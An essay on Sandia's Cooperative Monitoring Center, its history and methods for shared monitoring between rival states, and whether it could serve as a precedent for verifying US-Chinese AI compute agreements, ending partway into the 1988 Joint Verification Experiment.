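# Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center as a Precedent for Jointly Verified AI Compute Agreements

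## What the Cooperative Monitoring Center is and how its method works

The Cooperative Monitoring Center (CMC) is a program of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Since 1994, its staff have invited scientists, officials and military officers from other countries, including neighbors hostile to each other, to learn how sensors, cameras and shared data can help states check compliance with their agreements. The staff call this approach cooperative monitoring. The parties to an agreement collect, analyze and share agreed information, using technology and data open to all of them. Most of the center's work has concerned nuclear materials, borders and regional conflicts, but researchers now propose artificial intelligence (AI) agreements between states that also distrust one another. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration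 on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) names the center as a facilitator for technical talks.

A compute agreement commits states to limit or disclose their use of AI compute, meaning the specialized chips and data centers that train and run AI models, and the amount of calculation they perform. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, not on smaller projects. One rule it considers would require tests of how much a powerful new model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and would delay wide release until developers had dealt with any unmanageable risk. A government that follows such a rule may fall behind a rival that only pretends to, so each side wants verification, the process of judging whether another party is keeping the agreement. Verifiers would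 have to check the computing that a state declares and look for computing that it has not declared. The techniques in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) include sending inspectors to count chips and re-running a workload to confirm that it happened as stated. The field has only recently emerged as a research agenda, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). Diplomacy is no further along, and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting the new US-Chinese dialogue to an exchange of technical practices, well short of an arms-control-style deal.

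### Founding and present role

The idea for the center came from Arian Pregenzer, a Sandia physicist who had represented the US Department of Energy in chemical weapons negotiations. At the talks in Geneva after the Cold War, she noticed that negotiators promised too much of technology and did not fully understand its capabilities and limits. She also saw a new optimism, particularly in the Middle East, about settling old disputes. In Sandia National Laboratories' press release *Sandia’s Cooperative Monitoring Center promotes global security for 20 years*, she recalled thinking that the agreements "would be nothing if they weren't implemented". Implementing them required technology, and Sandia had plenty left over from monitoring the Soviet Union.

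The center opened in July 1994. Pregenzer, Vannoni and Biringer (1995), in *Cooperative Monitoring of Regional Security Agreements*, name its first sponsors as the Department of Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then a separate US agency. A later Sandia Lab News article, *Cooperative Monitoring Center turns 30*, credits the National Nuclear Security Administration with the launch, but that agency did not exist until 2000. Sandia's accounts also differ on whether the half dozen staff started in a portable building or in a strip mall outside Kirtland Air Force Base. The off-base address was practical because Sandia could not easily bring visitors from sensitive countries onto a military installation.

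Visitors could try out motion and intrusion sensors, seismic equipment for detecting underground nuclear tests, commercial satellite images, software for modeling the spread of pollution, and scale models of the checkpoints that monitor a facility's gates. Most of the equipment was commercially available, and Sandia could export all of it to most countries. The first big workshop drew participants from Israel, Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar and Oman. A second, on South Asia, had Pakistani representatives and American scholars. The center also offered sabbaticals. Sandia National Laboratories' *Visiting Research Scholars* describes a program the center has run since 1998 that often pairs people with opposing viewpoints to study measures their governments might adopt together. In the program's first year, a Pakistani international relations expert and a former Indian army major worked there on missile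 transparency between their countries. Sandia National Laboratories' *Unique Sandia facility celebrates 10 years* reports that people from 127 countries had toured the demonstration area by the center's tenth anniversary. Sandia had trained representatives of only 12 countries in cooperative monitoring concepts and system design.

More than 140 guests came to the center's 30th anniversary in September 2024. The center still has a demonstration area, with stations on arms control verification, nuclear safeguards, border security and the protection of dangerous materials. Its staff hold roundtables and write studies, including one on how to evaluate risks from emerging disruptive technologies. Much of its public program is now about geopolitics. Sandia National Laboratories' *CMC Speakers* lists 2026 seminars on Iran's leadership, Venezuelan oil, NATO and the war in Ukraine. In February 2026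 Jennie Gromoll, who spent 38 years in US government arms control and nonproliferation posts, spoke there about which lessons from that career still apply.

The Cooperative Monitoring Center is a facility for training, demonstrations and experiments at Sandia, a US laboratory, and US agencies pay for it. Despite its name, it is not a treaty body, and rival states do not run it jointly. *Cooperative Monitoring and Its Role in Regional Security* (Biringer, Olsen and colleagues, 1997), a report for the Department of Energy, presents the center's work as a way to advance American national security by calming regional tensions. Pregenzer and her co-authors wrote that Sandia's role was to help visitors acquire the tools to design their own systems, and that workshops should not prescribe a correct answer. The center came closest to operating a monitoring network when it collected data from experimental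 sensors at nuclear fuel stores in Australia and Sweden and at a test site in Idaho. None of those experiments involved one rival monitoring another. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, before the center existed.

### The rules of cooperative monitoring

The first requirement Pregenzer and her co-authors set is that every party can share the technology, which in practice means equipment that is unclassified and that the supplier can export to the countries concerned. States come to an agreement with unequal technical skills, and if only one of them can operate the sensors, the other has to take its word. Shared instruments give both sides a minimum ability to check for themselves. They also ease the suspicion that a device installed to check one thing is secretly collecting something else, because people who understand the device can find out what it records.

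All parties must also have equal access to the data. Pregenzer and colleagues therefore do not count the listening stations and reconnaissance flights that Israel and Egypt ran in the Sinai in the 1970s as cooperative monitoring, because the two countries exchanged none of the results. Shared data are worth little if one side suspects the other of doctoring them, so the center is interested in data authentication, which shows that nobody has altered a reading, and tamper indication, which shows whether somebody has interfered with the equipment.

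Sensors also produce false alarms, and a real event may have an innocent cause. The parties therefore need an anomaly procedure, a set of agreed steps for resolving odd readings before either side makes an accusation. Pregenzer and colleagues expect this to require people on site. A sensor can detect that something moved, but someone has to find out what it was and settle the matter with the other side.

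Finally, cooperative monitoring supplements a state's national means, which are the satellites, intelligence and other sources it does not share. Governments usually keep the right to decide for themselves whether a partner has complied, and they use everything they know. Shared data are especially useful in open argument because a government can cite them without exposing a secret source. But even when the shared readings show no violation, one government may conclude from evidence it will not show that the other is cheating, and no rule about sensors can settle that dispute.

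The rules have been stable. Biringer's *The Role of Cooperative Monitoring in Regional Security* (2003) and Sandia National Laboratories' training presentation *Cooperative Monitoring* (2008) gave nearly the same definition.

### Experiments before agreements

Pregenzer and colleagues wanted states to start monitoring before they had an agreement to verify. They proposed what they called cooperative monitoring experiments, in which technical experts from several countries collect and share the kind of data that a future agreement might need. Their large-scale example was the Group of Scientific Experts, which organized international exchanges of seismic data in preparation for a ban on nuclear tests. Smaller trials could cover border traffic, a demilitarized zone, a nuclear facility or the environment. They advised beginning with legitimate, permitted activities, where a surprising reading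 would not amount to an accusation.

A long political process may follow before an agreement that interests governments takes effect, and the argument for running an experiment is that technical staff can put this time to use. They can adjust the equipment to local conditions and get to know their counterparts, and policymakers get results they can use in drafting. Trials also reveal mundane but important problems. When Hungary and Romania made a demonstration flight in 1991 for their overflight agreement, the joint crew had navigational trouble that neither country had expected. Biringer and colleagues add that a trial lets states grow comfortable with the technology before they commit to anything.

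It is a good argument for being prepared, but a weaker one for thinking that experiments produce agreements. Pregenzer and colleagues expect the experience to serve as a base for a comprehensive agreement when political conditions allow one, but they do not quite claim that experiments produce agreements.

### The design sequence

The center teaches people to choose the sensors last when they design a monitoring system. Biringer and colleagues describe four stages.

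Designers begin with the context: the topic, the countries involved, the period and the broad goals. The goals determine how strict the monitoring should be. Pregenzer and colleagues warn that a rigorous system may be premature if governments mainly want to start a regional dialogue.

The next stage is the agreement, which may be a formal treaty or a confidence-building measure. A confidence-building measure, often a step short of a treaty, makes a state's activities more visible or predictable to its rivals. The parties turn broad goals into objectives and then into provisions. A provision specifies what the agreement controls, what type of control applies, and at what point in an object's life the control begins. For example, a limit on missiles could apply at the factory, at deployment or only at destruction, and inspectors would go to a different place in each case. If the parties ban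 an item without providing for verification, there is no point in designing a monitoring system.

The parameters come next, and Biringer and colleagues divide them into observables and signatures. An observable is an item or activity that the parties can monitor, and its signature is the measurable trait that reveals it. For example, a truck crossing a closed zone is an observable, and its signatures include its weight, its heat and the ground vibration it causes. Other signatures are chemical or isotopic, which is important for nuclear material.

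Designers compare monitoring options only at this point. They decide how much the system should do. A sensor that sounds an alarm at any movement is simpler than one that can tell a vehicle from an animal, and a camera that identifies the vehicle is more complex still. They also choose between instruments and human inspectors, or combine them, and weigh cost, staffing, reliability, false alarms and how quickly data arrive. Using several kinds of sensor raises confidence because a cheat has to defeat all of them. The most political choice is how to balance intrusiveness against vulnerability, because a system that collects very little information is easy for a suspicious government to accept but also easy to evade.

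When designers find that they cannot monitor a provision, the parties may have to return to an earlier step in the sequence and change the agreement until its provisions can be monitored. This is the practical answer to the problem Pregenzer saw in Geneva. If negotiators learn the limits of the instruments before signing, they can still change the text to avoid making promises that nobody can check.

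Biringer and colleagues' discussion of plutonium illustrates how such a revision might go. Instruments cannot account for all the plutonium at a reprocessing plant, which separates it from used reactor fuel, because measurement errors can reach 1 percent, a significant quantity at industrial scale. Instead of full accounting, Biringer and colleagues suggest a narrower first step for Japan's plants, which is to confirm that they handle only high-burnup fuel, the heavily used kind whose plutonium is less desirable for weapons. A gamma-ray detector can confirm this by measuring the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. They concede that this check would not control all plutonium rigorously.

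### A worked example: reactors in Northeast Asia

The longest example that Biringer and colleagues develop is a transparency scheme for light water reactors, a common type of nuclear power plant. States in the region were suspicious of one another's nuclear activities. China was uneasy about Japan's growing stock of plutonium, Japan and South Korea objected to Russian dumping of radioactive waste at sea, and North Korea had suspended its reactor program in exchange for a promise of two light water reactors. These reactors suited a shared scheme because each state would open the same type of plant that it wanted to see inside, so the burden would fall evenly. South Korea already had two plants of the American-designed System 80 series, North Korea was due to receive advanced models from that series, and early versions stood near Phoenix, Arizona. Japan and China had reactors of a similar type.

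One goal was to show that no state was using a power reactor to produce low-burnup fuel, which is lightly used and yields plutonium better suited to weapons. Biringer and colleagues offered a low and a high option.

Under the low option, states would exchange their fueling records and back them up with remote readings of each reactor's thermal power. Without the readings, neighboring states would have only the operator's word. The readings provide a rough check because in some reactor types the coolant temperature indicates when refueling could be taking place. If the temperature pointed to a refueling missing from the records, the neighbors could ask about it. Biringer and colleagues did not expect this level to resolve deep fears. They intended it to set a cooperative tone, build trust between plant operators and their foreign peers, and show that the political benefits were worth the inconvenience.

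Under the high option, a video camera would record the fueling area whenever a sensor detected activity, so neighbors could watch fuel movements. The thermal data would be authenticated so they could trust that nobody had altered the power readings. But each state would have to accept a camera inside its reactor building. Schemes this rigorous might also give neighbors fuel accounting data that states normally show only to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites.

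Much of the hardware was already in use in a Department of Energy remote monitoring project with sites in Argentina, Australia, Japan, Sweden and the United States. Each sensor reported by radio to a processor at the site and identified itself with an authentication code. The processor could request video when a sensor tripped, and it stored up to 10,000 event records in case the outside connection failed. An operator anywhere in the world could retrieve the data with a password. At the Barsebäck reactor in Sweden, motion in a lift or above the reactor pool started the camera, and both the Swedish regulator and Sandia could dial in. Biringer and colleagues judged that even this provided only very modest transparency, useful mainly for confidence that nobody was diverting material on a large scale.

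The regional scheme, by contrast, was a proposal. The Department of Energy had picked the scenario, and the center's staff worked from a hypothetical agreement. They also outlined how the countries might reach a real one. Workshops and a prototype at Sandia would come first, then a trial at one site in the region, then an extension to partner states, and the final agreement would be negotiated after that. The department could run the first experiments with each country separately, and neighbors would join when they were comfortable with the technology and the political climate was favorable.

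## What shared monitoring achieved and where it stopped

Sandia's staff took much of their method from agreements others had already carried out. Pregenzer and colleagues examined three: the separation of Israeli and Egyptian forces in the Sinai, the joint nuclear inspections of Argentina and Brazil, and the overflights between Hungary and Romania. All three began before the center opened, so they are evidence about the method rather than the center.

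### The Sinai Field Mission

After the 1973 war, Israeli troops still held the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route for large armored forces across the Sinai. In September 1975 Israel agreed to leave the passes if outsiders would watch them. United Nations troops inspected the zones where each side had to limit its forces, and the United States set up the Sinai Field Mission, which began monitoring the entrances to the passes in February 1976. Vannoni (1998), in *Sensors in the Sinai*, puts the number of sensors at 200 to 300. All were off-the-shelf, unclassified and exportable, and they varied a good deal in what they could detect.

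| Sensor | What set it off | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Ground vibration | Vehicles at 500 m, people at 50 m |
| Acoustic | Sound, once a seismic sensor had triggered three times in 20 seconds | Vehicles at 100 m, people at 30 m |
| Magnetic | Moving iron or steel | A medium truck at 15–20 m, a person with a rifle at 3–4 m |
| Strain cable | The weight of whatever crossed it | Buried under roads, up to several hundred meters long |
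| Infrared beams | An object breaking the beams, in an order that gave its direction | A gap of 3–17 m |

A video camera covered the one pass entrance that had no watch station. The mission also tried an infrared imager for use in fog and dust, but removed it because it was unreliable.

The sensors only alerted people. Two operators in each watch station read the signals off paper charts, then used binoculars or night scopes to find out what had passed. If they saw a violation, a State Department officer at the base camp reported it by teletype at the same time to Israel, Egypt and the United Nations, sometimes within five minutes. A joint commission, with a UN chairman and representatives of both countries, then dealt with the matter.

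The sensors went off an average of 200 times a day, almost always for innocent reasons. About 6,000 vehicles entered the sensor fields each month, mostly with permission. A herd of gazelles could look like people on foot. Rodents gnawed the electrical connectors, which tasted of salt from the technicians' hands, until the technicians started wearing gloves. In nearly four years the mission reported only 90 violations, all minor. It attributed 67 to Israel, 2 to Egypt and the rest to unidentified aircraft or people. Vannoni attributes the imbalance partly to the location of the sensor fields, which were close to the Israeli lines and well away from the Egyptian ones. The totals alone are therefore a poor measure of how well each side complied.

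The mission was also useful when nobody had broken a rule. Early on, Israeli small-arms practice and Egyptian construction blasting each made the other side fear that fighting had resumed, and the mission quickly explained the noise.

The system cost $92.7 million to run until it closed in January 1980. It did not meet all the standards that the center later taught. The sensors could not show whether anyone had tampered with them, and they sent their signals by unencrypted radio, so both governments had to trust the Americans who operated the system. Pregenzer and colleagues considered it a potential weakness that neither Israel nor Egypt helped run it. They thought a good next step would have been to bring in technicians from both countries, who would then have met routinely. US officials had considered hiring foreign nationals, but they did not want to depend on Israel, Egypt or the UN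 force. After the 1979 peace treaty, the mission turned to inspecting troops and weapons, and its teams then included a liaison officer from the country under inspection.

It is hard to say how much the sensors contributed to peace. Vannoni calls the confidence they created, together with UN monitoring, a major contributor to the treaty. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office found in *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977) that the mission had met the conditions set by Congress. But in a passage that Vannoni quotes, they judged its surveillance and reporting "of secondary importance to the actual American presence in the area". The Defense Department had advised that the sensors could work remotely with far fewer staff, but officials kept the larger number because they wanted Americans to be visible. The UN force's commander, Ensio Siilasvuo, thought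 the mission added very little security and found its equipment old-fashioned.

Vannoni replies that both sides could understand and trust simple equipment, and that small pieces of ground can decide a war. This is a fair answer to Siilasvuo but not to the auditors. If the American presence was the main reason the monitoring worked, two rivals that bought the same sensors but had no guarantor could not expect the same result.

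### Agreements the parties ran themselves

Argentina and Brazil set up shared monitoring with little outside help. Both had pursued nuclear weapon programs and resisted joining the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, partly because they thought it favored states that already had the bomb. In 1980 they began to cooperate on civilian nuclear fuel. From 1987 their heads of state visited each other's uranium enrichment plants. In 1991 they agreed to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, exchange lists of facilities and inventories, and create the Argentine-Brazilian Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Each country supplied half of the agency's 50 inspectors, who had carried out 56 inspections by December 1993. At the end of 1991 the two countries brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspections supplement their own.

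Pregenzer and colleagues suggest this slow sequence as a possible model for other regions. But their history also shows that before the inspectors started work, civilian governments had replaced military ones, both economies were weak, and nuclear suppliers were tightening their export rules. By 1990 Brazil had acknowledged ending a bomb program. The inspectors could confirm that the two governments had changed course, but had not persuaded them to do so.

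Hungary and Romania moved much faster, because both wanted more openness at once. Their 1991 agreement let each country fly over the other four times a year, for up to three hours or 1,200 kilometers, using a type of camera that both had. Technicians from both sides developed two sets of film together in the host country. Each side kept a set to compare with the other's, so doctored pictures were a minor worry. The equipment was modest because neither country could afford better. Seventeen countries sent observers to the trial flight in June 1991, and Pregenzer and colleagues credit the agreement with helping the wider Open Skies negotiations, which produced a treaty the following March.

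The agreement did not limit any weapons or activities, however. A photograph might reveal something alarming, but it could not show that either country had broken a limit, so the shared film never had to support such an accusation.

### The center's own projects

The center's sensor trials in Australia and Sweden did not involve rival states. Its work with rivals was smaller in scale than the older agreements and mostly did not deal with weapons.

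In South Asia the center mainly produced studies. *Fostering Nonproliferation in South Asia* (Betsill, Littlefield and colleagues) reports that the 1998 missile study, by Nazir Kamal of Pakistan and Pravin Sawhney of India, suggested ways openness could prevent accidents and misjudgments. Later studies were often by pairs of retired officers. Two air marshals proposed cooperative surveillance flights, and two brigadiers worked out how India and Pakistan might withdraw from the Siachen Glacier and each verify that the other had left. The center also started a project in which researchers from the region tested river water and shared the results over the internet.

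In Betsill and colleagues' account, the center's clearest effect was to prompt further talks. The Pakistani researcher Ayesha Siddiqa studied naval cooperation there in 2000, which led to a Canadian-sponsored Track 2 dialogue (unofficial talks without government representatives). Two retired admirals then developed project proposals at the center, including one for a zone to keep the two countries' fishermen apart. Betsill and colleagues do not credit any of this work with producing an agreement between the two governments.

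The center's weather project got rivals to exchange data. Sandia National Laboratories' 2014 anniversary release named the partners as Israel and Pakistan, almost certainly a slip for Israel and the Palestinians. An earlier Sandia release, *Palestinian and Israeli environmental researchers collaborate in Sandia program*, identifies them as Hebron University, the Palestinian environment ministry, Ben-Gurion University and an Israeli agricultural research center. *The Middle East Sustainable Land Use Initiative* (1998), published in LTER Network News by a network of ecological researchers, also says the center invited Israeli and Palestinian scientists.

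The partners used four weather stations, two in Israel and two in Palestinian-controlled parts of the West Bank. Each measured rainfall, temperature, wind and soil moisture every hour. The two sides collected and shared the readings weekly, and the center put them on a public website. The data were useful to ecologists, but Pregenzer's aim was to teach the partners to exchange and discuss measurements routinely, as an arms control agreement would also require. Hazem Qawasmeh, a Palestinian engineer, said that politics had caused earlier joint projects to fail, and that this one succeeded because the scientists kept politics out "at any cost". Renewed Israeli-Palestinian violence interrupted the exchange in 2000.

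Some regional contact continued. LTER Network News reported that in September 2001 the center paid for a data management workshop in Bonn, part of a drylands program involving Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Tunisia and the Palestinian Authority. In 2003 the center set up a sister facility in Amman, which Sandia led and Jordanians staffed. This appears to be the facility that Sandia called the Middle East Scientific Institute for Security in a 2014 release, where several US agencies have held training.

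The center's most tangible result is at the Allenby Bridge, a crossing on the border with Jordan. Kent Biringer, a Sandia manager, said the center fostered cooperation between Jordan and Israel in 2004 that led to explosives detection portals there. People and goods crossed faster, with fewer invasive searches, which Biringer said eased tension. Both countries stood to benefit every day from working portals. But the portals were used to screen travelers and cargo and were not used to verify whether either government was keeping its commitments.

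### The exchange with China

In the 1990s the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, tried technical cooperation with China, a rival of the United States. Their scientists worked with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and with the civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy. Direct technical work between laboratories of different states is called a lab-to-lab exchange. The State Department approved this one in July 1994, workshops began in 1996, and joint projects followed in 1997.

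The center's role in the exchange is unclear. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), a detailed account by Sandia's manager for the China projects, does not mention the center. Sandia's 2014 release states that the center worked with the Chinese on arms control and nonproliferation in the early 1990s, but gives no details. The exchange is therefore better evidence about Sandia and its partner laboratories than about the center.

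Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos until 1997, had wanted a broad program that started with basic science. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he recalls that the State Department restricted the early work to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards, with officials from six agencies overseeing it. Each country paid its own costs, and the Chinese received no money.

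The main project was a demonstration near Beijing in mid-1998 (Hecker dates it to June, while Prindle, writing shortly beforehand, expected July). The two sides fitted out a vault-like room containing nuclear material at the civilian institute to show how a country can protect and track such material. The Chinese provided the room, the material and measuring instruments, and the Americans provided intrusion sensors, a display for controlling entry and alarms, and accounting software. The two rivals did the engineering jointly, but the purpose was to help China guard its own material, and China did not have to prove anything about its weapons to the United States.

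A second proposal, which came closer to verification, failed. In 1996 the American side suggested that the two countries jointly analyze seismic signals from mining. Knowing what ordinary blasting looks like would help scientists interpret readings from the network that monitors the nuclear test ban. The weapons academy declined because it considered the work outside its scope. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's test program, declined because it feared revealing information that others could use to work out the yields of past tests.

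That fear was reasonable. The size of a seismic signal depends on the rock as well as the bomb, so someone who knows the rock better can estimate the yields of past explosions more accurately. Hecker recounts that Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, brought rock samples home from a visit to the Lop Nur test site in the early 1980s so that the laboratory could analyze them for this purpose. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that the United States later estimated Chinese yields more precisely because of what American visitors had learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels. Mining data are harmless on their own, but the other side could combine them with records it already had, and no agreement to share the new data equally would have prevented that.

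The exchange ended in an espionage scandal. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced US thermonuclear weapons. Press coverage centered on Los Alamos and one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, who spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. US agencies and Congress strongly discouraged further contact, and China cut off the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

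Scholars at Stanford University found that the Cox Report got some important facts wrong and reached unwarranted conclusions. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, but thought China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel also urged the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately and noted their possible value. Livermore defended the exchange in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), insisting that elaborate controls had been in place from the beginning.

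Livermore and Hecker both had reputations to protect, but the dates support them about the joint projects. Evidence of stolen warhead information reached the CIA in 1995, before the program's first workshop, so the projects cannot have been the source of the stolen information. The dates do not rule out the earlier visits, which began in the 1970s. The Americans were curious too. Three of the five who toured Lop Nur in 1990 had ties to US intelligence analysis.

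Attempts to revive the exchange stalled because China wanted a letter from the US government stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. In 2005 and 2006 the head of the US nuclear weapons agency could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Work resumed with China's civilian institute, and the two countries secured radioactive sources near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, but the weapons academy mostly did not take part. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for the exchange to resume with less sensitive work. Hecker writes that the exchange has yet to recover.

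### How strong the evidence is

Sandia's own staff wrote or supplied most accounts of the center's success. The claim that the Allenby Bridge portals eased tension comes from Biringer, who spent much of his career on this work. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Lab Showcases Mixing Arms Control and Development* describes the center as a neutral place for foreign visitors, but it quotes only a Sandia vice president. LTER Network News is independent of Sandia and confirms that the Middle Eastern projects existed, although the center was paying members of that network to teach at the Bonn workshop. No outside body seems to have evaluated whether the center changed the outcome of any negotiation.

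Such an evaluation would be difficult because governments sign agreements for many reasons, and a study by two retired officers is at most a small one. The center can fairly claim credit for the studies, the weather stations, the portals and the institute in Amman, which other people can count. The claim that these built trust between governments depends on the word of participants, who were volunteers and mostly liked one another.

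Outsiders did examine one of the older cases, the Sinai mission, and their doubts about its sensors make it the best-tested example here. But the three older cases that Pregenzer and colleagues chose were all successful agreements between governments that already wanted to settle. Without failures for comparison, we cannot tell from them how often this kind of monitoring works, or whether it can keep two states in an agreement when one is losing interest. The weather project and the China exchange come closer to testing that, because politics stopped both while the scientists were working well together.

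## Who invokes the center in proposals on AI

The clearest proposal to use the Cooperative Monitoring Center for AI comes from Sandia. In their April 2025 report, Camp and Bachman discuss how the United States and China might cooperate on AI over the following four years, and they suggest three jobs for the center, none of which involves monitoring compute. Researchers outside Sandia who write about verifying AI agreements mostly draw on nuclear treaties and on a 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests.

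### What Sandia proposes

Camp and Bachman give the most detail on the center's job of running unofficial talks, either Track 2 or Track 1.5 (which include some officials). They count at least eight such US-Chinese dialogues on AI since 2022, two of them specifically on the safety and governance of the most advanced systems. Most participants had backgrounds in foreign policy or the military, so Camp and Bachman want more scientists, engineers and company representatives to take part. The US national laboratories would provide a venue for technical talks. The center would contact participants, pick topics and run the discussion "as a neutral third party".

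The center would also help prepare official talks on military AI by looking for topics that both governments could accept. Finally, it would study whether an international AI governance body would serve the US national interest. China wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance, and one popular proposal would model a new agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Camp and Bachman argue that Sandia understands both AI and the mandates of such bodies well enough to judge the idea.

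These roles are hard to combine. The center could plausibly act as a neutral host for Israelis and Palestinians, or for Indians and Pakistanis, because the United States was not a party to their disputes. In talks between the United States and China, it would belong to one side and also advise that side on its interests. Camp and Bachman point to a closer precedent, the center's work with American and Russian scientists in the 1990s, but do not say what it achieved. Nor do they mention the laboratory exchange with China that ended in the espionage scandal. Officials in both countries would probably bring it up if an American nuclear weapons laboratory invited Chinese AI researchers.

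The report proposes no limits on compute and no system for monitoring it. Camp and Bachman advise that official talks concentrate on military rather than commercial uses of AI, because the Trump administration does not want regulation to hold back American companies. This reasoning weighs against a compute agreement, which would mostly affect commercial data centers.

Camp and Bachman are also recommending their own laboratory. Their suggestion may still be right, but a request from a negotiator or an independent verification researcher would be better evidence that someone wants the center's help.

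### The talks it would join

Technical laboratories have so far had little role in official US-Chinese talks on AI. At a summit in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold the talks, and delegations met in Geneva the following May. In Camp and Bachman's account, the American side included the National Security Council and the State and Commerce Departments. China sent its foreign and science ministries, its internet regulator and several other bodies. Camp and Bachman list no one from the Energy Department or its laboratories.

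The Geneva meeting produced little. Afterward the United States criticized China's misuse of AI, and China objected to US "restrictions and pressures", probably meaning the export controls on advanced chips. This disagreement matters for a compute agreement because the parties would have to count the same chips that one of them is trying to keep from the other.

The main result came in November 2024, when the two presidents agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman describe no arrangement for checking this promise.

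Unofficial talks have done more of the patient work that the center used to sponsor in other regions. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and national security for more than five years. Its participants have published a glossary so that both sides use terms the same way. A related working group simulates military uses of AI to develop rules for AI weapons.

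In early 2025 the Trump administration had not yet said whether it would continue the official talks. In 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander proposed an exchange of technical practices for the new dialogue. That exchange could use a technical host, but it would not require either government to prove anything about its data centers.

### Lessons from nuclear treaties

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most detailed comparison with earlier verification systems. It examines treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Soviet and US-Russian limits on missiles and bombers, and bans on nuclear tests. It does not discuss Sandia or the center.

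In each of these three groups, Baker finds that the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. Weaker systems did fail, including the IAEA's original inspections, which covered nuclear sites that states had declared and missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Part of Iraq's weapons program was in buildings next to sites that inspectors visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program, the IAEA negotiated powers to look beyond declared sites, but many states have still not accepted them.

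Baker applies this history to rules on training AI systems with very large numbers of specialized chips. Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems could be reduced to the scale of those that nuclear negotiators handled. States would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them, and an initial verification system. That system can have gaps, as long as governments can close them quickly once they have the political will.

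The nuclear record offers some support for both. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia let inspectors count the warheads on a missile through soft covers that hid the design. The two sides had also reached that openness gradually. The first US-Soviet arms agreements relied on satellites and other national means, partly because Moscow thought inspectors would spy. A 1987 treaty introduced inspections for intermediate-range missiles, and a 1991 treaty extended them to long-range weapons. Cost might not be a barrier either. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large AI data centers would cost about the same as nuclear nonproliferation inspections or less, and the IAEA's verification budget was around $150 million in 2022.

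But Baker lists several limits to the comparison. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can collect, while computing leaves no obvious equivalent. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to work out what a piece of software was doing. And governments negotiated nuclear verification after they had seen what the weapons could do, whereas some of the dangers of AI are still speculative. However, far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can mine or process uranium, which helps verification.

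The good record of the strongest systems also rests on few tests. Baker knows of almost no state besides Iran that pursued nuclear weapons while the IAEA had its wider powers there. These systems may be excellent deterrents, or they may just have covered states that had no wish to cheat. Baker did most of this research as a contractor with the policy team at OpenAI, a company that such a treaty would regulate.

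Baker advises starting with a limited system and the center advises starting with a trial, but the two approaches would commit governments to different things. A limited treaty system already has legal powers, which states can expand. Either side can leave one of the center's experiments without consequences, so an experiment is easier to begin but a weaker basis for inspections.

Other papers use nuclear and military treaties in a similar way. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws on past security agreements for routine inspections, continuous monitoring and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site because they suspect a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors' physical access to data centers can often substitute for the ideal technical methods, many of which do not exist yet.

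*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, cites the Open Skies Treaty, which links it indirectly to the Hungarian-Romanian flights that the center studied. It also mistakenly lists the Biological Weapons Convention among treaties with third-party verification, though the convention has no inspection system.

An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, draws a less comfortable lesson from the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. According to the article, each government's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to tolerate, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The technical understanding that Pregenzer wanted negotiators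 to have might have narrowed the disagreement over inspections without settling it.

*Article IX*, the section of If Anyone Builds It's draft AI treaty on verifying limits to AI research, cites the International Science and Technology Center, rather than Sandia's center, as a precedent. The cited center grew out of an American program to secure weapons in the former Soviet Union, and it paid former weapons scientists to do civilian work. This precedent suits a treaty that would place auditors in organizations that used to do AI research.

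### The Joint Verification Experiment

Proposals for joint technical work on AI often cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it. The size of a distant explosion was hard to measure, and President Reagan had accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit. In the experiment, each country hosted a nuclear test and let the other's scientists measure it on site. The scientists compared seismic readings with measurements from a cable buried close to the explosion. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

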